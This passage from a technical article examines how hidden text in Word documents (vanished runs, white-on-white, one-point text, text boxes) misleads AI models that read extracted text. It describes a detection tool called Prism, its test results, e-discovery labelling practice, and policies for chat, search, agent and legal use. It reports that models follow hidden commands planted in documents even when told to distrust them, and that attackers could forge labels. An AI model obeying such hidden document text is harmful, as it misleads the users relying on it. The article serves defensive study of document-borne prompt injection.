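
The sequence matters for hidden fragments. Prism removes the hidden "un" before it joins any runs, so the prefix can't attach itself to "authorized".

In the second step, besides handling w:vanish, Prism deletes white text, but only if the page is white too. It includes a header, footer or footnote only if the body refers to it, because Word doesn't show the others. If a file stores the same text twice, once for current programs and once for older ones, Prism keeps only the current version.

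Text boxes are harder, because the file doesn't fully determine where they appear on the page. As a rule of thumb, Prism treats boxes within about six points of each other vertically as one line and reads them by horizontal position. It sends any box it can't place to a second component, the render oracle, which draws the document with both LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look and has an image-reading model transcribe the two pictures. If the transcripts agree, Prism uses their text order. Otherwise, it reports that part of the document as ambiguous.

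Li gives the example of a paragraph that reads "the contract is valid" with a floating text box containing the word "not". Depending on where a program puts the box, a reader may see "the contract is not valid". The file alone doesn't determine which version a reader sees, so Prism reports the ambiguity instead of picking one.

For the supplier's contract, Prism should produce:

```
Delivery takes 30 days.
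The price excludes tax.
Contract period
The contract ends in May.
```

Sentence D is still there because Li describes no rule for font size. The half-point run that Li's text-layer check missed also passed Prism's static check, which uses only the file. Li hasn't yet tested the full oracle, which reads the picture, on tiny text. The oracle might never check sentence D, since Prism uses it for text whose position is uncertain, and D is in an ordinary paragraph.

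Li doesn't mention collapsed headings either, so E probably stays too.

The rule for white text would delete the visible "Delivery time" from its dark blue cell, as noted earlier, and may keep sentence C, whose near-white FEFEFE doesn't exactly match the page. Li refers to "an explicit w:vanish" but doesn't explain how Prism handles styles. In two of the four versions of sentence B, styles alone determine whether Word shows the sentence. A developer building something similar could fill these gaps with the run-by-run procedure from the previous section.

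### Replacing an extractor or checking it

Prism can run in two modes. In the first, it replaces the application's extractor, and the model receives only Prism's text. In the second, the application keeps its extractor, and Prism compares the extractor's output with its own reconstruction and reports four kinds of difference: hidden content the extractor included, visible content it missed, values that look different on the page, and text in a different order.

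For the supplier's contract, a check of python-docx should report B and C as hidden content that got into the extracted text. It wouldn't report D, because Prism's text also contains D.

Li tested the first mode on the 28 additional files that had misled three models every time when the models read MarkItDown's output. Prism's output matched the human view in all 28, and the models never repeated the false reading when they read it. However, Li wrote these files for the kinds of attack that the static check was built to handle. The results show that changing the wording or the numbers doesn't defeat Prism, but an attacker would choose a method that Prism doesn't cover, such as tiny text.

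A broader test used marker documents with text in every place Li had identified in Word and Excel files. Prism returned nothing from the 17 places a reader can't see, and everything from the ten visible places in Word files. Every extractor in Li's survey missed at least one of those ten.

To measure false alarms, Li ran the checking mode on 193 harmless files from Apache POI's test collection. It flagged five (2.6%), three presentations and two Word files. Several of the five contained text a reader wouldn't see, but Li counted them all as false alarms because nobody had meant any harm.

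The rate for Word in the collection was 2 in 54 files, or 3.7%. With so few files, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%. An organisation should probably expect more flags than Li got, because about 7% of the Word files in Li's larger sample contained hidden text, and the checker should report every such file if the extractor returns that text.

Speed isn't a reason to avoid the static check. It took about 0.5 milliseconds per document on average, and 0.1 for a Word file, far less than MarkItDown. The oracle is much slower, and about 21% of Word files contain a text box or text in a drawing and might need it. For a collection of 10,000 Word files, that works out as follows:

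```
static check on all files       10,000 x 0.1 ms   =   1 second
MarkItDown on all files         10,000 x 63 ms    =   about 10 minutes
render oracle on 21% of files    2,100 x 12 s     =   7 hours
```

A company could spread the seven hours over several machines or run the oracle only on important files. In a chat, though, a user whose contract contains a text box would notice the 12-second wait.

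### When removal destroys what the reader needs

If the supplier delivers after 60 days and the customer sues, sentence B might be the most important sentence in the file, because it suggests that the supplier expected the delay. A program that removed hidden text to protect an AI assistant would have deleted this evidence.

Lawyers dealt with this problem long before chat assistants existed. In lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant electronic files, a process called e-discovery. Software then prepares the files for review. In 2011, LexisNexis announced a feature that detects hidden text in Word files during import (*new enhancements to law prediscovery help streamline data processing*). EDRM, an e-discovery organisation, recommends in *3.0 Text, Metadata and Image Extraction* that processing software offer an option to include hidden content because it may be crucial in search and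 review.

Courts and lawyers write this into their rules for exchanging files. In a group of lawsuits against hotel companies, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Order Governing Discovery of ESI* includes "any hidden content, when available" in extracted text. The Sedona Conference's *Specifications for Production* (2025), a set of terms that lawyers can copy, calls for extracted text and explicitly excludes OCR text when a party hands over original electronic files that have gone through processing software.

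Thomson Reuters describes the reverse. It is sensible for a judge to use an assistant that reads only the visible page, as protection against a filing like the one in Connecticut. If a lawyer used the same assistant to search an opponent's files for evidence, and the assistant worked as described, it would miss sentence B.

Removal can also damage visible text, such as a run-in heading, if the remover deletes more than the hidden paragraph mark. Sentence E needs similar care because a strict copy of Word's default view would omit it, even though the author of a collapsed heading expects readers to click on it. Without the contract's end date, an assistant would be less useful and no safer.

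Tools also make mistakes. Whalen's hidden-text remover deleted most of a document because it misjudged the text in a table. A tool that only labelled text would have produced 460 wrong labels but left the document intact.

### How e-discovery software labels unseen text

DISCO, an e-discovery service, copies "hidden text" and "invisible text" into separate searchable fields. It defines invisible text as text in the same colour as the document's background. A lawyer could find sentence B by searching for `hiddenText(60)` and sentence C by searching for `invisibleText(certified)`. The documentation doesn't list tiny text or collapsed headings.

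ZyLAB's *Hidden Content* describes a compromise in which the review screen omits a Word file's hidden text, but searches find it and an icon warns the reviewer that it exists. The reviewer has to download the original file to read the hidden text. The icon turns red if detection failed, and a status field shows whether the analysis succeeded, failed or never ran.

Relativity's "Has Hidden Data" field is either "Yes" or blank. According to Relativity's *Mapping processing fields*, it is never "No" because failing to find hidden data doesn't guarantee that a document has none. This is a good rule for AI applications too. However, one of Relativity's methods for extracting text from Word files always leaves the field blank. A blank can therefore mean that the software found nothing or that it didn't check. ZyLAB's status field would distinguish these two cases.

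Software for other purposes may leave out hidden text unless someone asks for it. Micro Focus' *Show Hidden Content* lists hidden text in Word files as off by default, though a setting can turn it on, and comments as on by default.

White text causes trouble even for lawyers who exchange page images. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon warns that searches and text extraction pick up text that matches the background colour, although an image or printout won't always show it. One side may then have an image of the contract that lacks sentence C and a text file that includes it.

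### Labels for a model

A label that works for a lawyer may not work for a language model. If an extractor put labels inside the running text, a hidden "1" in front of "30 days" would split the number and might confuse the model. It is probably safer to keep the two kinds of text apart:

```
TEXT ON THE PAGE
  1  Delivery takes 30 days.
  2  Contract period
  3  The contract ends in May.     (collapsed by default)

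TEXT THE READER MAY NOT HAVE SEEN
  after line 1   Delivery takes 60 days.       hidden
  after line 1   The supplier is certified.    white on white
  after line 1   The price excludes tax.       one point
```

With this version, an assistant could tell the customer that the contract gives a delivery time of 30 days and that a hidden sentence gives 60. It could also mention the tax condition, which would have been lost if such text had been removed.

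For sentence B, Word can supply the labels. A program can read each paragraph with the IncludeHiddenText switch on, read it again with the switch off, and compare the results. Similarly, sample code in Microsoft's *TextRetrievalMode.IncludeHiddenText property (Word)* tests whether selected text is all hidden by turning the switch off and checking whether the result is empty. As described earlier, this approach needs a copy of Word and doesn't help with C or D.

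Li didn't test labelled text, so it isn't known how reliably models would use such labels. A label on a hidden command may not stop a model from following it. In the closest evidence, tests by Liu and colleagues, the prompt marked where the document began and ended and included an instruction not to trust it, yet several models followed most of the commands they received as text. The supplier could also type a fake label into the contract, such as "TEXT ON THE PAGE" inside a hidden passage, so the application should store the labels separately from the document's own words.

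It is safer to give the first list to the model and the second to the user. Thomson Reuters recommends a similar approach for suspicious text: "Flag it, show it, let the human decide."

### Which policy suits which use

No single policy works everywhere, because people want different things from the same file. These choices seem reasonable on the evidence so far:

| Use | What the model gets | What happens to B, C and D |
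|---|---|---|
| Chat upload | text on the page, plus E | the user sees a short list of them |
| Search index | text on the page, plus E | the index stores them in a separate field |
| Agent | the file, plus a report from a checker | the report lists them before the agent acts |
| Legal review | everything, with labels | reviewers can search and read them |

In a chat, the person asking has usually seen the document or could open it, so the answer should match the page. The list protects the customer from losing the tax condition in D. If hidden text is as common as in Li's sample, a notice about it would appear for about one Word file in 14, which most users could tolerate. Li recommends Prism's replacing mode for chats and search indexes because the developer controls the software that reads the file.

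A search index needs stricter treatment than a chat because the people who get answers from it may never open the contract, and because the index cuts documents into passages. A warning at the top of the contract could end up in a different passage from sentence C, so a search for "certified" might return the claim without the warning. Keeping sentence C out of the main index avoids this, and an administrator can still find it if it is stored in a separate field, like DISCO's.

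For coding agents, Li recommends the checking mode, because agents choose their own tools and can open the original file anyway. They may also have a good reason to read hidden text, for example when editing the whole document. An agent could do harm by acting on hidden text, so the application could ask the user to approve any step that relies on a flagged passage.

Legal review for evidence is the one use where removing such text is plainly wrong. The lawyers' software should extract everything and show where each sentence came from, and an AI summary should do the same, so that nobody quotes invisible text as if it had been visible on the page. When a judge reads a filing, however, the judge's assistant should work from the visible page and report any invisible text to the court, because the other side can only answer what it can see.
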